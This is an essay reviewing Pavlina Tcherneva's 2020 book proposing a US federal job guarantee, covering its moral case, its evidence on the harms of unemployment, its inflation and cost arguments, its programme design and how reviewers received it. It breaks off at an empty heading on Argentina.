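# Pavlina Tcherneva's "The Case for a Job Guarantee" (2020): the proposal and its reception

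## What the book argues and who reviewed it

In her short book *The Case for a Job Guarantee* (Polity, 2020), the American economist Pavlina Tcherneva argues that the US government should permanently offer a public-service job at a living wage to anyone who wants one. Tcherneva is a professor at Bard College in New York State and president of its Levy Economics Institute. She first joined the institute as a forecasting fellow in 1997, according to its *The Levy Institute Welcomes Pavlina R. Tcherneva as Incoming President*. The Financial Times listed the book among its economics books of the year, and it has come out in nine languages.

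Tcherneva wrote the book before the pandemic. It went to print in December 2019, when US unemployment was 3.5 percent, near its post-war low, and the first chapter opens with "Unemployment? What unemployment?" By the time HuffPost interviewed her about it in 2020, Americans had filed 40.8 million jobless claims. Anne Eydoux (2022) notes in *La garantie d'emploi. L'arme sociale du Green New Deal* that Tcherneva, in a preface added afterwards, points out that many governments had found the money to fight the virus.

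Tcherneva defines a job guarantee as a policy that provides "an employment opportunity on standby to anyone looking for work", whatever their circumstances or the state of the economy (quoted in Anupama Kumar's 2020 *Book Review*). Nobody has to take the job. She also calls the scheme a public option for jobs, meaning a service open to all alongside private ones, like public schools. The jobs would pay a single base wage, $15 an hour in the book, which private employers would have to match.

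The NAIRU, or non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment, is the unemployment rate below which economists expect inflation to keep rising. Many call it the "natural" rate, and it gives central banks a reason to slow the economy when unemployment falls too far. Tcherneva rejects the concept and wants to replace the pool of unemployed people with a buffer stock of workers on the public payroll. A buffer stock is a reserve that the government buys when demand is weak and releases when demand is strong. Spending on these workers would rise in recessions and fall in booms without a new political decision, making it an automatic stabilizer. Tcherneva belongs to the school of Modern Monetary Theory (MMT), which holds that real resources and inflation, not tax revenue, limit a government that issues its own currency. The main rival to her proposal is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular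 cash payment to everyone with no condition of work or need.

Tcherneva wrote the 140-page book for general American readers. Daniel Haim (2021) goes through its six chapters one by one in *Jobgarantie*. Tcherneva begins by asking readers to imagine returning to the unemployment office, where the clerk now also has a list of local public-service jobs with health care and affordable childcare. The second chapter covers the costs of unemployment, and the third presents the guarantee as a new social contract. The fourth covers funding, the fifth describes the programme's design and answers common objections, and the sixth explains its place in a Green New Deal, the plan to cut emissions and create jobs together.

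### The moral argument

Tcherneva reasons by analogy with things that society already treats as basic. Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. The United States already guarantees some goods to everyone. Her examples include public schooling, public libraries, a defence lawyer in court and, since 1933, insurance on bank deposits up to a limit.
2. With needs as basic as food and schooling, nobody accepts a "natural" shortfall. She asks readers to imagine hearing of "a natural level of starvation equal to 5 percent of the population".
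3. Unemployment does comparable harm to the people who go through it and to those around them.
4. So the government should guarantee a job too.

The idea goes back at least to 1944, when Franklin Roosevelt included a right to work in his proposed Economic Bill of Rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights also included the right in 1948.

Tcherneva's analogy with hunger is effective against the comfortable sound of the word "natural" in "natural rate of unemployment". But an economist who believes in the NAIRU can accept everything she says about hunger and still believe in it, because the NAIRU is a prediction about prices. Nobody thinks that feeding the last 5 percent of the population would make inflation accelerate. If the prediction is right, the analogy shows how much society asks of the unemployed for everyone else's benefit, which is a good reason to compensate them or look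 for another way to control inflation. Whether another way exists is a macroeconomic question that the moral argument can't settle.

Tcherneva also assumes, without saying so, that a public job would prevent the harm. She has some evidence for this. In *Unemployment* (2017), her paper comparing joblessness to an epidemic, she cites research by Crost, who found that subsidized public work makes people much happier than unemployment does.

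### The evidence of harm

Sheila Collins, in *Review of The Case for a Job Guarantee*, gives the fullest list of the harms the book describes. The list includes disease, early death, lost earnings, stunted growth in children, urban blight, crime and right-wing extremism. The 2017 paper covers largely the same harms and includes figures.

Nordt and colleagues, using data from 63 countries, attributed one in five suicides to unemployment. Researchers using long-run Danish records found excess mortality of 32 to 37 percent among unemployed men in their 20s, 30s and 40s. The effect was smaller for men in their 50s and unclear for women over 30. Couch and colleagues found that Americans who had been out of work for a long time in the recessions of 1980–82 still had higher mortality twenty years later.

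Unemployment also lowers earnings permanently, partly because employers avoid people with gaps in their work history. Eriksson and Rooth found that employers treat nine months of unemployment like four years of missing work experience. The most useful estimate for Tcherneva's argument may be an older one by Winkelmann and Winkelmann, who found that 85 to 93 percent of the harm from unemployment is non-financial. If that is roughly right, unemployment benefits don't address most of the harm.

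Tcherneva also argues that the harm from unemployment spreads to families and towns. She cites research linking a parent's unemployment to malnutrition, worse mental health and poorer school results in children. Raphael and Winter-Ebmer's most conservative estimate was that falling unemployment accounted for nearly 40 percent of the drop in US property crime during the 1990s. For towns, she relies on an animated map of county unemployment from 1990 to 2016, in which joblessness spreads outward from places hit by mass layoffs. In the recovery it shrinks back from the edges, but the centre never fully recovers. She concludes that "one unemployed person throws another one out of work", because people without wages stop spending at local businesses.

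This evidence is uneven. The map suggests contagion, but neighbouring counties often depend on the same industries, so a single shock could produce the same pattern with little contagion. The rise in "deaths of despair" among working-class white men, which Tcherneva takes from Anne Case and Angus Deaton, followed a loss of stable blue-collar work that began in the 1970s and continued well after the Great Recession. The harm seems to come from the disappearance of good jobs, and it's not obvious that a $15-an-hour public job would undo it. Justin Holt (2023), in *A proposal for achieving full employment*, describes most of the harms in the book as "correlated" with unemployment, which is more cautious than saying unemployment causes them.

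In *What if every job seeker got a living-wage job?*, published in strategy+business, Theodore Kinni repeats from the book an estimate by the economist Bill Mitchell that unemployment cost the United States nearly $10 billion of output a day during the Great Recession. That is hard to believe, because it comes to about $3.6 trillion a year, a quarter of the country's output at the time, even though unemployment peaked at 10 percent. Mitchell's figure for 2007, $500 million a day, is far more plausible.

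Cyprien Batut's more basic objection, in *Travail pour tous* (2021), is that Tcherneva blames unemployment for harms that come from losing a job. A machinist whose plant closes loses the value of skills that only that plant could use, even if she starts a guaranteed job the next morning. This objection seems right for part of the lost earnings. It fits the other findings less well, because the employers in Eriksson and Rooth's research were reacting to the length of the gap in employment, which a guaranteed job would close.

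Batut also points to a French trial, Territoire Zéro Chômeur ("zero-unemployment territory"), which created jobs for people long out of work. Participants were more likely to be in work than comparable people outside the trial, but after four years the pilot areas were doing no better overall than the comparison areas. The French scheme differs a good deal from Tcherneva's, and at first it favoured the people furthest from employment, so it is weak evidence about her proposal. The result counts slightly against the hope that jobs for the unemployed will revive their towns.

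### People between jobs

Some unemployment is just people moving between jobs. A nurse who leaves one hospital in May, looks for a better post in June and starts work in July counts as unemployed in June, though no one has wronged her. Hunger is different because going without food serves no similar purpose. If people like her make up a good part of the official rate, then a rate above zero is not a scandal, and the comparison with 5 percent of children being shut out of school is misleading.

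Among the reviewers, Batut comes closest to this objection. He says that unemployment insurance already gives people time to search or retrain, and that Tcherneva underrates it. He also worries that once a job is available to anyone who wants one, others may judge people more harshly for turning it down to keep looking.

Tcherneva's own wording provides a fair answer. The children in her example are those who "wanted to but were unable to" get schooling. In the FAQ on the book's website, she also says she expects the programme to attract people who are involuntarily unemployed, or who work part-time for lack of full-time work. The nurse can ignore the offer. So the objection doesn't defeat the case for the guarantee, but it does mean that the official unemployment rate is the wrong measure of the injustice. The right measure would be the number of people who would take a base-wage job today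 if offered one.

Nobody knows that number, and Tcherneva's own counts are probably too high. She holds that jobseekers outnumber openings even at the peak of a boom. In the 2017 paper she counts 12.4 million people who wanted full-time work and 5.7 million openings, a ratio of 2.2 to one. Her count includes many more people than the 6.6 million who were officially unemployed that December. If only the officially unemployed are counted, the ratio falls to about 1.2 to one, and during 2018 openings came to outnumber them. By the time the book went to print, there was a national shortage of jobs only under the broader definition of jobseekers.

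National totals obscure large differences between places and between workers. Many counties had unemployment above 10 percent even in good years, and a job opening in Denver is of little use to someone in a depressed mill town whom employers pass over anyway. The comparison with schooling is sound for these people. But they are only some of the unemployed, and Tcherneva's case would be stronger if she had tried to count them.

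### Kalecki's objection

Even if the moral argument is sound, the Polish economist Michał Kalecki gave a reason in 1943 to doubt that any capitalist democracy would act on it. He wrote in *Political Aspects of Full Employment* that most economists by then agreed government spending could produce full employment, but he expected business leaders to fight it for three reasons, which Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* reproduces. They dislike government interference in employment as such, public investment and subsidies to consumption, and the social and political changes that lasting full employment would bring. The Political Quarterly's *Rediscovering Kalecki* explains the third reason, the famous one, by noting that the threat of dismissal counts for little when a worker can easily find another job.

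Tcherneva largely accepts this account of what employers want. Batut notes that she herself draws on Kalecki to argue that subsidies to firms will never produce full employment, because firms have no interest in reaching it. According to Haim, Tcherneva replies that employers' resistance is real but has been overcome before, as when reformers over the past century won minimum wages, shorter hours, social insurance and a ban on child labour.

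The precedents are encouraging, but none removed the threat of dismissal, which Kalecki thought employers would defend hardest. Roosevelt's right to work came closest, but it failed in Congress. A better reply to Kalecki may be the programme's design. Martin Watts (2021), in *Book Review*, observes that job security for the low-paid is unlikely to give better-paid workers more bargaining power. An engineer earning $60 an hour would still fear dismissal if the guaranteed job paid $15. The employers with most to lose would be those who pay less than the base wage or offer worse conditions, and Tcherneva openly wants to put pressure on them. She told HuffPost that the meatpacking industry's dependence on low wages and migrant labour is "a model that has to end".

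The public seems to support a job guarantee, at least in polls. In 2019, the think tank Data for Progress found that 55 percent of eligible voters supported a federally funded one and 23 percent opposed it. Kinni thinks Tcherneva does "a terrific job" of answering the usual objections, but he thinks the prospects for a job guarantee, like those for universal health care, depend on whether people will share the wealth they produce together, and he doesn't have much faith that they will. Unlike Kalecki's worry about employers, this one concerns voters, and a poll question that leaves out the cost of a job guarantee can't do much to answer it.

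### The reviewers

Several of the book's reviewers already wanted a policy like the one it proposes. Watts, of the University of Newcastle in Australia, wrote in the Journal of Social Policy that MMT has informed his academic work for more than twenty years. He calls the case convincing, but would like a second edition to cover more on inflation and on which jobs could expand and shrink with the economy. Collins, a political scientist, reviewed the book for the National Jobs for All Network, which campaigns for its own version of a job guarantee. She finds Tcherneva's answers to objections compelling and regards the differences between the two plans as matters for allies to discuss. Haim's review in the Austrian journal Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft is just as favourable. He writes that the demand sounds utopian after decades of neoliberal labour policy, but that Tcherneva shows it need not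 be.

Kumar, who has researched social protection for informal workers in India, found the book's case convincing in her review for the LSE Review of Books. But she asked why a job guarantee is better than a UBI, and whether short-term public jobs would teach skills that private firms need. Kinni, writing in the business magazine strategy+business, had doubts about the public but called the book a strong case for an idea whose time has come again. Holt, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reviewed the book on the bureau's website. He summarizes it neutrally, suggests it for introductory courses, and notes that its length leaves little room to appraise competing theories.

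The two French reviewers are the most critical. Batut, in La Vie des idées, calls the book important and says it deserves its success, but thinks the policy is probably not a miracle cure. Eydoux, in Travail et Emploi, finds the programme attractive but thinks Tcherneva passes too quickly over its limits. No outright hostile review has surfaced, but none of the eight reviewers wrote for a free-market outlet or defended the NAIRU against Tcherneva.

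## Whether guaranteed jobs would steady prices, and what they would cost

### The case against the NAIRU

Tcherneva thinks economists don't know whether inflation takes off when unemployment falls too low. In Haim's summary of the book's case, neither the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) nor the European institutions have a reliable theory of inflation, and they keep setting the NAIRU too high and then revising it. The most extreme example is Spain, where the European Commission accepted an unemployment rate of 26.6 percent as natural in 2012, during the euro crisis, then lowered its estimate in steps as the economy did better than expected. Collins reports that the book also cites Fed chairman Jerome Powell's admission under oath that the relationship between unemployment and inflation had collapsed.

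American experience before the pandemic suggested the same thing. By early 2018 unemployment was in the 4 percent range, which many economists considered full employment or better, yet inflation had been below the Fed's target for five years. *Public Service Employment* (Wray, Dantas and colleagues, 2018), the Levy Institute report behind the book's cost figures, makes this point. Tcherneva is one of its five authors.

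These failures show that nobody can estimate the NAIRU accurately enough to base policy on it. An estimate that rises to 26.6 percent because unemployment has risen mostly measures recent unemployment, and a government that trusts it will leave far too many people out of work. But there could still be some level of unemployment below which wages and prices keep pushing each other up, even if economists only learn what it was afterwards.

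The inflation after 2020 gave both sides some support, because the link between unemployment and prices now looks weaker than central banks had assumed but hasn't disappeared. US inflation fell from a peak of 9.1 percent in June 2022 to 3 percent a year later, while unemployment was 3.6 percent at both dates, which counts against the idea that only unemployment can bring inflation down. In *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard found that most of the surge came from energy and food prices and from shortages of particular goods. They found that tight labour markets had a smaller but longer-lasting effect, and they expected that the Fed would eventually need a better balance between jobs and workers.

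In June 2023, on the podcast Macro N Cheese, Tcherneva complained that the Fed was trying to reduce employment "even if inflation does not emerge from the labor market", and called the job guarantee the only alternative. Her complaint is more convincing than her remedy, because if expensive fuel and scarce car parts raised prices, a pool of public workers would have done little to stop the increases.

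Economists outside the mainstream had criticized the NAIRU for decades before the book. *The Job Guarantee: MMT's Proposal for Full Employment and Price Stability* (2022) attributes their lack of success to the absence of a policy that could deliver full employment and stable prices together, a gap the buffer stock is meant to fill.

### One recession and one recovery

Tcherneva explains how it would work most fully in *The Job Guarantee* (2018), a working paper that preceded the book. She compares the scheme to the US government's purchases of surplus crops, which Congress authorized in 1935. By buying at an official price whatever farmers can't sell, the government stops the market price from falling below it. Tcherneva would have the government do the same for labour, at the base wage.

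Take a town with a furniture factory that pays $22 an hour.

1. Orders dry up and the factory lays off 200 people.
2. Anyone who can't find other work, and prefers a job to unemployment benefits, takes a public one at $15.
3. Their pay falls by about a third. On benefits alone most would have cut back harder, and the local diner and cinema would have laid off staff in turn. With steadier spending, more of those businesses keep their workers.
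4. Federal spending rises in the town as the layoffs happen, because the programme has more people to pay.
5. Orders return and the factory offers $20 or $22. Its old workers leave the public jobs, the programme doesn't bid to keep them, and federal spending falls as private spending recovers.

The base wage puts a floor under pay in a slump. In a boom, a firm that needs staff can hire people from guaranteed jobs for a little over $15 an hour instead of bidding up wages to attract competitors' workers. Watts adds that people in guaranteed jobs would be ready for work, so firms could hire them without much training. This is plausible, given that employers tend to be wary of applicants with long gaps in their work history.

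The comparison with crops has limits, though, because workers are less interchangeable than bushels of wheat. A boom may leave hospitals short of nurses and builders short of electricians, and a pool of people who maintain trails and help in classrooms won't hold down pay for either job. Unemployed people also restrain wages partly because they are desperate, and the guarantee is meant to end that desperation. It should therefore restrain wages for low-paid work less than unemployment does, since workers who lose their jobs could take one at $15 an hour.

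Watts, who thinks Tcherneva writes too little about inflation, explains that if the government expected too much inflation, it could cut spending or raise taxes until more workers moved from private jobs into guaranteed ones. This is close to what the Fed does now with interest rates. It implies that some share of the workforce has to be in guaranteed jobs for inflation to stay stable, and there is no reason to think economists would estimate that share any better than they have estimated the NAIRU. But a worker who lost her private job could now move to one that paid $15 an hour with health insurance, which would matter a great deal to her. Tcherneva's proposal makes the trade-off between jobs and prices less cruel, but doesn't remove it.

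### One rise in prices, or many

Tcherneva accepts that prices would probably go up when employers first have to match the base wage. But in her reply to critics, *The Job Guarantee and the Economics of Fear* (2018), she writes that "a one-time increase in the price level is not inflation", because inflation means prices that keep rising. If a café raises its lowest wage from $10 to $15, it might raise the price of a coffee from $3.00 to $3.30. A year later the coffee still costs $3.30, so it adds nothing to that year's inflation. According to Fullwiler's *Macroeconomic Stabilization Through an Employer of Last Resort*, the size of the initial jump depends partly on how far the new wage is above the lowest existing one.

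This works only if the base wage then stays fixed. If the law tied it to prices, the rise in the price of coffee to $3.30 would push up the base wage, which would push up the price of coffee again. Tcherneva therefore rejects indexing. Congress would review the wage every few years and raise it in line with productivity (output per hour of work).

The harm from indexing the base wage to prices would depend on how much other workers' pay rose with it. Suppose a 10 percent rise in the base wage raises prices by 1 percent. Indexing would then raise the base wage by another 1 percent, which would add 0.1 percent to prices, then 0.01 percent, and prices would settle about 1.1 percent higher rather than spiral. They could spiral if better-paid workers won matching raises each time, because most of each wage rise would come back as higher prices and each round of increases would be almost as large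 as the last. Indexing would also cause wages to jump whenever the price of oil did.

Watts objects that leaving the wage unindexed would reduce labour's share of national income, and a simple calculation supports this. If productivity grows by 1.5 percent a year and prices by 2 percent, a worker's pay has to rise by about 3.5 percent a year to remain the same share of what she produces. Under the book's rule it rises by 1.5 percent. Her share therefore shrinks by roughly the rate of inflation each year, and after ten years it is 18 percent smaller. Labour's share of the whole economy would fall by less, since better-paid workers could still negotiate raises, but the loss would fall on the people Tcherneva most wants to help.

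According to Collins, the reviews are meant to preserve a decent standard of living. The productivity rule can't do that when prices rise faster than productivity, as they did after 2020. By December 2023, a $15 wage bought about what $12.60 had bought in December 2019. Congress could raise the wage to make up the difference, but workers and employers would learn to expect such increases, and the base wage would in effect be indexed to prices. Watts points out that Britain and Australia review their minimum wages every year with little if any effect on employment. An annual review might be a better compromise than rare, large increases, though it would make the base wage less fixed, and the buffer stock relies on a fixed wage.

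The economists Mejia and Albrecht (2022), in *On Price Stability with a Job Guarantee*, doubt that governments would keep to such a rule. They add a job guarantee to a standard model in which a government promises low inflation. If workers and firms set wages based on that promise, the government can gain by breaking it, because surprise inflation raises employment for a while. But workers expect this and demand higher pay, so the inflation arrives without the extra jobs. The paper finds that a job guarantee does nothing to stabilize prices once these incentives are taken into account. It compares the guarantee with a rival policy in which the central bank aims for steady growth in total spending.

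They address a claim made by MMT economists in general, using a simple model, but their worry applies directly to the base wage. With 15 million people earning it and many more whose pay depends on it, a government facing an election would be tempted to raise it. Governments that support farm prices have often given in to the same temptation.

### What one job costs

At $15 an hour for 2,080 hours (40 hours a week, all year), a full-time worker earns $31,200. Benefits worth 20 percent of her pay bring the cost to $37,440. Materials and administration, at 25 percent of that, bring it to $46,800. In her 2018 paper, Tcherneva expects 11 to 16 million people to enrol. If they all worked full-time, the programme would cost about $515 billion to $749 billion a year, or roughly 2.5 to 3.6 percent of US GDP in 2018.

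The same paper puts the direct cost at only 1.3 to 2.4 percent of GDP. The figures come from the Levy Institute's simulation, and Wray and colleagues' assumptions explain the gap. Because some people would work part-time, they assume an average week of 32 hours, which cuts the cost by a fifth. They also calculate both benefits and materials as a percentage of wages alone, so the two add 45 percent to the wage bill instead of 50. A companion note from the Levy Economics Institute (2018) swaps the two percentages, but the total is the same. The cost per worker is then $36,192. For 15 million workers that is $543 billion, which matches the average annual cost Wray and colleagues report for the larger version of their programme.

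The rest of the gap comes from keeping the wage at $15 for ten years. In the forecast Wray and colleagues use, GDP in current dollars grows by about 4 percent a year, so a programme with a frozen wage gets cheaper relative to the economy even if nobody leaves it. The larger version's cost falls from 2.41 percent of GDP in 2019 to 1.74 percent in 2027, and the smaller version's from 1.81 to 1.33 percent. Tcherneva's range of 1.3 to 2.4 percent therefore runs from the smaller programme in its last simulated year to the larger one in its first full year. Wray and colleagues acknowledge in a note that wage increases would raise these figures, though they think a stronger economy might shrink the programme enough to compensate. The book promises raises in line with productivity, so its programme should cost more in later years than the simulated one. Tcherneva has since revised the proposal in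 *After the Wreckage* (2026).

### The Levy simulation

Wray and colleagues used the economist Ray Fair's statistical model to forecast the US economy from 2018 to 2027. They then added a job guarantee that begins in early 2018 and reaches full size a year later, and measured how far the results moved from the original forecast. They tried a smaller and a larger version, which differ in how many people accept the jobs. The results below assume that the Fed doesn't raise interest rates in response.

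| Change from the forecast | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| People in guaranteed jobs, at the peak | 11.6 million | 15.4 million |
| Extra private-sector jobs, at the peak | 3.3 million | 4.2 million |
| Extra real GDP per year, at full strength | $445 billion | $560 billion |
| Extra inflation in 2020, the peak | 0.63 points | 0.74 points |
| Extra inflation by the end of 2027 | 0.11 points | 0.09 points |
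| Net federal cost before interest, 2018–22 | 1.13% of GDP | 1.53% of GDP |
| Net federal cost before interest, 2023–27 | 0.83% of GDP | 1.13% of GDP |

The net cost is lower than the direct cost because workers pay taxes and claim fewer benefits, and because their spending creates private jobs. Tcherneva's 2018 paper puts it at 0.8 to 2 percent of GDP, as does the FAQ on the book's website. Collins reports that the book gives 0.98 to 1.33 percent. The book's figures are ten-year averages of the net costs in the table, which exclude interest on the extra government debt. With interest, the larger version averages about 1.5 percent. The top of the 2018 range seems to come from model runs in which the Fed raises rates, making the debt more expensive.

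Collins compares the book's figure with military spending, which was 3.1 percent of GDP in 2023. This makes the programme look cheaper by comparison than it is, because the military figure doesn't subtract the taxes that soldiers pay. It is fairer to use the programme's direct cost, and by that measure the larger version would cost more than the military if everyone worked full-time.

Tcherneva thinks the true net cost could be far lower. Wray and colleagues count savings only on unemployment benefits, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and a tax credit for low-paid workers. They leave out other possible savings, such as those on prisons, which Tcherneva says cost an average of $35,000 per inmate per year, nearly as much as the pay and benefits of a guaranteed job. She may be right, but she concedes that estimating these savings would take a more elaborate model,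 so they shouldn't count for much yet.

The biggest doubt is who would sign up. Wray and colleagues expect most recruits to be unemployed, outside the labour force or in part-time work, and only about 160,000 to leave full-time jobs. That number is a quarter of the full-time workers who earn the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour or less, so it leaves out everyone who earns between $7.25 and $15. The Niskanen Center's *The Economics of a Job Guarantee*, a critique of the Levy plan and a rival plan, cites an estimate that about 42 percent of US workers, more than 65 million people, earned less than $15. If one in ten of them switched to a guaranteed job, the direct cost would rise by about $235 billion a year.

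Tcherneva replies that employers would match the wage and keep their staff. Many would, but this would raise their costs and therefore prices. Wray and colleagues allow for this by assuming that average private pay rises by a fifth of the gap between the programme's pay and the minimum wage. They believe this overstates the effect, but if a fifth is too low, their inflation figures are too low as well. The Niskanen Center worries that employers who have to raise wages would hire fewer people or offer fewer hours, and leave the rest to the public programme.

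The simulation also provides little evidence about recessions, because the forecast behind it doesn't include one. Its results describe a large, permanent spending programme in a fairly steady economy, while the case for a buffer stock depends on what happens in slumps and booms. Fullwiler, who did the modelling, had earlier simulated a simpler programme over past business cycles and found that it steadied both output and inflation. That is better evidence for the mechanism, but the programme he tested was much smaller and less generous than the one in the book.

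If the Fed reacts as it has in the past, Wray and colleagues' model has it raising interest rates by up to one percentage point. Peak inflation falls by less than 0.2 points, but about a million private jobs are lost, and 600,000 to 900,000 more people end up in guaranteed jobs. Wray and colleagues conclude that the Fed would do better to wait. If it didn't, the programme would be larger and more expensive than in the headline results.

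### Who pays

Tcherneva thinks the question "who pays?" rests on a mistake. As Haim summarizes it, she makes the standard MMT argument that the US government issues the dollar and creates demand for it by requiring taxes in dollars. The government creates money when it spends and removes money when it taxes. Federal taxes therefore redistribute income and change behaviour, and the real limit on spending is the supply of workers and materials. Collins adds Tcherneva's political point that the government always seems to find money for bank bailouts, wars and tax cuts for billionaires.

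This argument fits a job guarantee better than most spending, because many of the people the government would hire are idle. But 3 to 6 million of the expected recruits already have part-time jobs, and all the recruits would spend their new wages on things like food, housing and cars. If the economy can't produce enough of these, prices rise, and people whose incomes don't keep up can buy less. Those people would include the guaranteed workers if their base wage weren't indexed to inflation.

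Thomas Palley, a Keynesian economist who shares MMT's opposition to austerity, makes a similar criticism in *Money, Fiscal Policy, and Interest Rates* (2013). He argues that MMT oversimplifies the problem of reaching full employment with stable prices, because it neglects the trade-off between the two and the difficulties facing economies open to trade. He was writing seven years before Tcherneva's book, but his criticism also applies to her version, and the buffer stock only partly addresses it.

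Congress would still have to approve the money. In a 2018 paper, Tcherneva proposes funding the programme like disaster relief, with a basic annual budget (later a rolling average of past spending) and supplementary bills when layoffs push spending above it. This is hard to reconcile with her claim that the programme would be an automatic stabilizer, because Congress would have to vote for the extra money in the middle of a crisis. In early 2009 nearly a million Americans a month were becoming unemployed, and every extra million full-time guaranteed jobs would have cost about $47 billion a year. According to Collins, the book also offers the option of paying for the programme out of the general budget, like Medicare's prescription drug benefit. This is the better choice, because spending on that benefit depends on how many people enrol.

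For readers who don't accept MMT, Collins describes the plan of the National Jobs for All Network, which would set up a Full Employment Trust Fund. The fund would receive the extra taxes that guaranteed workers pay, the money saved on benefits they no longer claim, and other savings. A tax on trading securities could cover a shortfall. In a severe recession the fund could borrow from the Fed and repay the loan over ten years. The network believes that unemployment already costs governments more than a job guarantee would. The Levy simulation doesn't support this, because it still shows a gap of $235 billion to $354 billion a year before interest after counting extra taxes and some savings. The network's plan also pays many workers more than the base wage. The tax on securities would probably have to raise a lot of money.

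The MMT argument doesn't apply to every country. Haim points out that the book doesn't discuss countries such as Austria, which gave up their own currencies when they joined the euro and must keep their deficits within EU limits. Tcherneva had co-written a paper on the subject a year earlier, proposing a treasury for the whole eurozone. Haim lists other ideas, including jointly issued bonds, a second national currency for paying guaranteed workers, and a gradual start that relies on the programme's own boost to growth. Citing an analysis of an Austrian scheme, Aktion 20.000, he also suggests that a guarantee only for the long-term unemployed could eventually pay for itself. American states have the same problem as Austria, since they can't issue dollars and nearly all of them have to balance their budgets, so Tcherneva wants the federal government to fund the jobs even though local governments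 and charities would run them.

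## How the jobs would be created, paid and run

In the book's fifth chapter, Tcherneva explains how the programme would work. Collins counts seven design features there, and Tcherneva's 2018 working paper gives most of the reasons for them.

1. The jobs are voluntary and open to anyone of legal working age. A narrower offer would miss many of the people employers already pass over, such as former prisoners and people with disabilities.
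2. The programme is permanent. Governments have usually created jobs programmes in a hurry, after a crisis had begun. Tcherneva compares hers to the national stockpile of medicines, which the government fills before an epidemic.
3. Everyone gets the same wage and benefits. The benefits are health insurance, childcare, paid leave and Social Security. A single package sets a minimum for the whole economy, because nobody has to accept a worse one elsewhere.
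4. The federal government pays and local organizations manage. Only the federal government can easily spend more in a recession, while people in a town know best what the town needs. Tcherneva suggests that Washington might pay just 85 percent, with local organizations contributing materials or buildings so that they have a stake in the work.
5. Unemployment offices keep a bank of jobs. They already handle benefits, training and job searches, but have too few jobs to offer. They would collect projects in advance from states, cities, cooperatives, social enterprises and non-profits with no religious or political purpose.
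6. The work is public service, especially care for people, communities and the environment. Tcherneva thinks large construction projects are a poor fit, because they are hard to start and stop with the business cycle and mostly employ skilled men.
7. The programme offers training, credentials and apprenticeships, so that people can move on to better-paid work.

In Tcherneva's examples, a non-profit repairs trails and monitors eels and herring. A former coal town floods its abandoned mines to make lakes and replants the forest around them. Artists put on plays and teach free classes, and young people at risk of getting into trouble help run the after-school activities meant for them.

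### From layoff to placement and back

For example, one of the workers laid off by the furniture factory goes to the job centre, where she can claim unemployment benefits or choose from a list of local jobs. She claims benefits but finds no work before they run out, so she returns and chooses a job repainting classrooms at the public school, which lets her start after she drops off her son. The Labor Department pays her $15 an hour through the state, and the school supervises her. Meanwhile, the job centre helps her study for a high-school equivalency certificate. When the factory calls her back at $20 an hour, she leaves, and the school either gives the job to someone else registered at the centre or postpones painting the last few classrooms.

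The job guarantee differs from workfare, which requires people to work in return for benefits. Under Tcherneva's plan, people who turned down a job would keep any benefits they already had. It is less clear what would happen to the benefits of people who accepted one. In the FAQ on the book's website, Tcherneva says that people who take a job will stop receiving unemployment insurance "or other anti-poverty assistance". Many would earn too much to qualify anyway. But under the 2018 income rules, a parent with three children could earn $31,200 and still get help with food, and Tcherneva doesn't explain why the parent should lose it.

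The plan also differs from ordinary public employment. A city normally decides it needs two librarians and picks the best applicants, whereas a job guarantee starts with the applicants and has to find useful work for each of them. Governments have run work relief programmes before, but Holt notes that job guarantee proposals are based on the assumption that full employment is possible only if everyone who wants paid work can get a public job.

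### Work that can wait

The book lists many useful jobs, but Watts thinks it would be hard to identify ones that can grow and shrink with the economy, especially if they have to be close to workers' homes. Bruenig (2017), in *More Job Guarantee Muddle*, had made a similar objection to a plan from the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The plan's examples included childcare and home care for disabled people, which nobody wants to see disappear when the economy booms. He exempted the academics behind the job guarantee from this criticism, but Tcherneva's own list includes care for the elderly.

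Tcherneva replies that all employers deal with people joining and leaving, and that the job banks would always have projects ready. This is a good answer for work on trails and classrooms, which can wait a year, but not for daily care, such as helping an old man get dressed. Care homes also lose staff often, but they can raise pay until someone applies. A guaranteed job pays a fixed wage, and only people who happen to need work nearby are likely to take it.

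The problem would be smaller if the programme always employed a few million people. Tcherneva expects it to settle at 2 to 10 percent of the labour force, or about 3 to 16 million people. In principle, the first 3 million could do work that has to continue and the rest could do work that can wait. But those are national figures, and a prosperous town might have almost nobody in the programme.

### From $7.25 to $15

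Watts also thinks that raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 in one step would certainly cause huge disruption, because nobody knows how many workers would leave private jobs. He suggests raising it in two steps, first to about $10. Tcherneva accepts that the programme may be large until low-wage employers match its terms.

She points out that full-time pay at $15 an hour is above the poverty line for a family of five. At $10 an hour, it would be $20,800 a year, roughly the 2018 poverty line for a family of three. Watts's first step would therefore delay the living wage, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for finding out how many people would enrol. The disruption would also vary a lot by location. By 2020, large employers in Seattle already had to pay more than $15, while employers in Mississippi could still pay $7.25.

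### Whether the jobs lead anywhere

Kumar questions whether the jobs would teach skills that private firms need, and mentions Uber and Deliveroo as examples of today's private sector. Repairing trails may not prepare people for work at either company. Kumar reads Tcherneva as answering that people would learn useful skills, and that it would be fine if some of them never left the programme, because providing jobs is a goal in itself.

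The second answer fits the moral argument for the guarantee but not the argument about prices, because the buffer stock restrains wages only if private firms want to hire the people in it. The research on this isn't encouraging. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) summarizes earlier studies of programmes for the unemployed, which found that help with job searches and training for particular industries somewhat improve people's later chances of regular work, but public employment generally doesn't.

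### One wage or the local rate

The National Jobs for All Network would pay people in guaranteed jobs what local public employees earn for the same or comparable work. According to Collins, Tcherneva objects to paying different rates because arguments over who deserved which rate caused political trouble during the New Deal, and because a programme that paid skilled workers more would compete with private firms for them, which would weaken its effect on prices. Watts agrees with her about this.

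The single wage creates a different problem. A city that pays its groundskeepers $24 an hour could leave their jobs unfilled when they retire and ask for guaranteed workers, whom Washington would pay $15. Tcherneva would have the Labor Department reject projects that displace existing workers, but it's hard to prove that a city would otherwise have filled a vacancy. Paying the local rate would stop the programme from undercutting public employees, but the city would still have an incentive to replace them because Washington would pay the wages. A third plan, by the economists Mark Paul, William Darity and Darrick Hamilton, would let only government agencies run projects. That would keep out badly run charities but wouldn't reduce the city's incentive to replace its own employees.

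### Argentina

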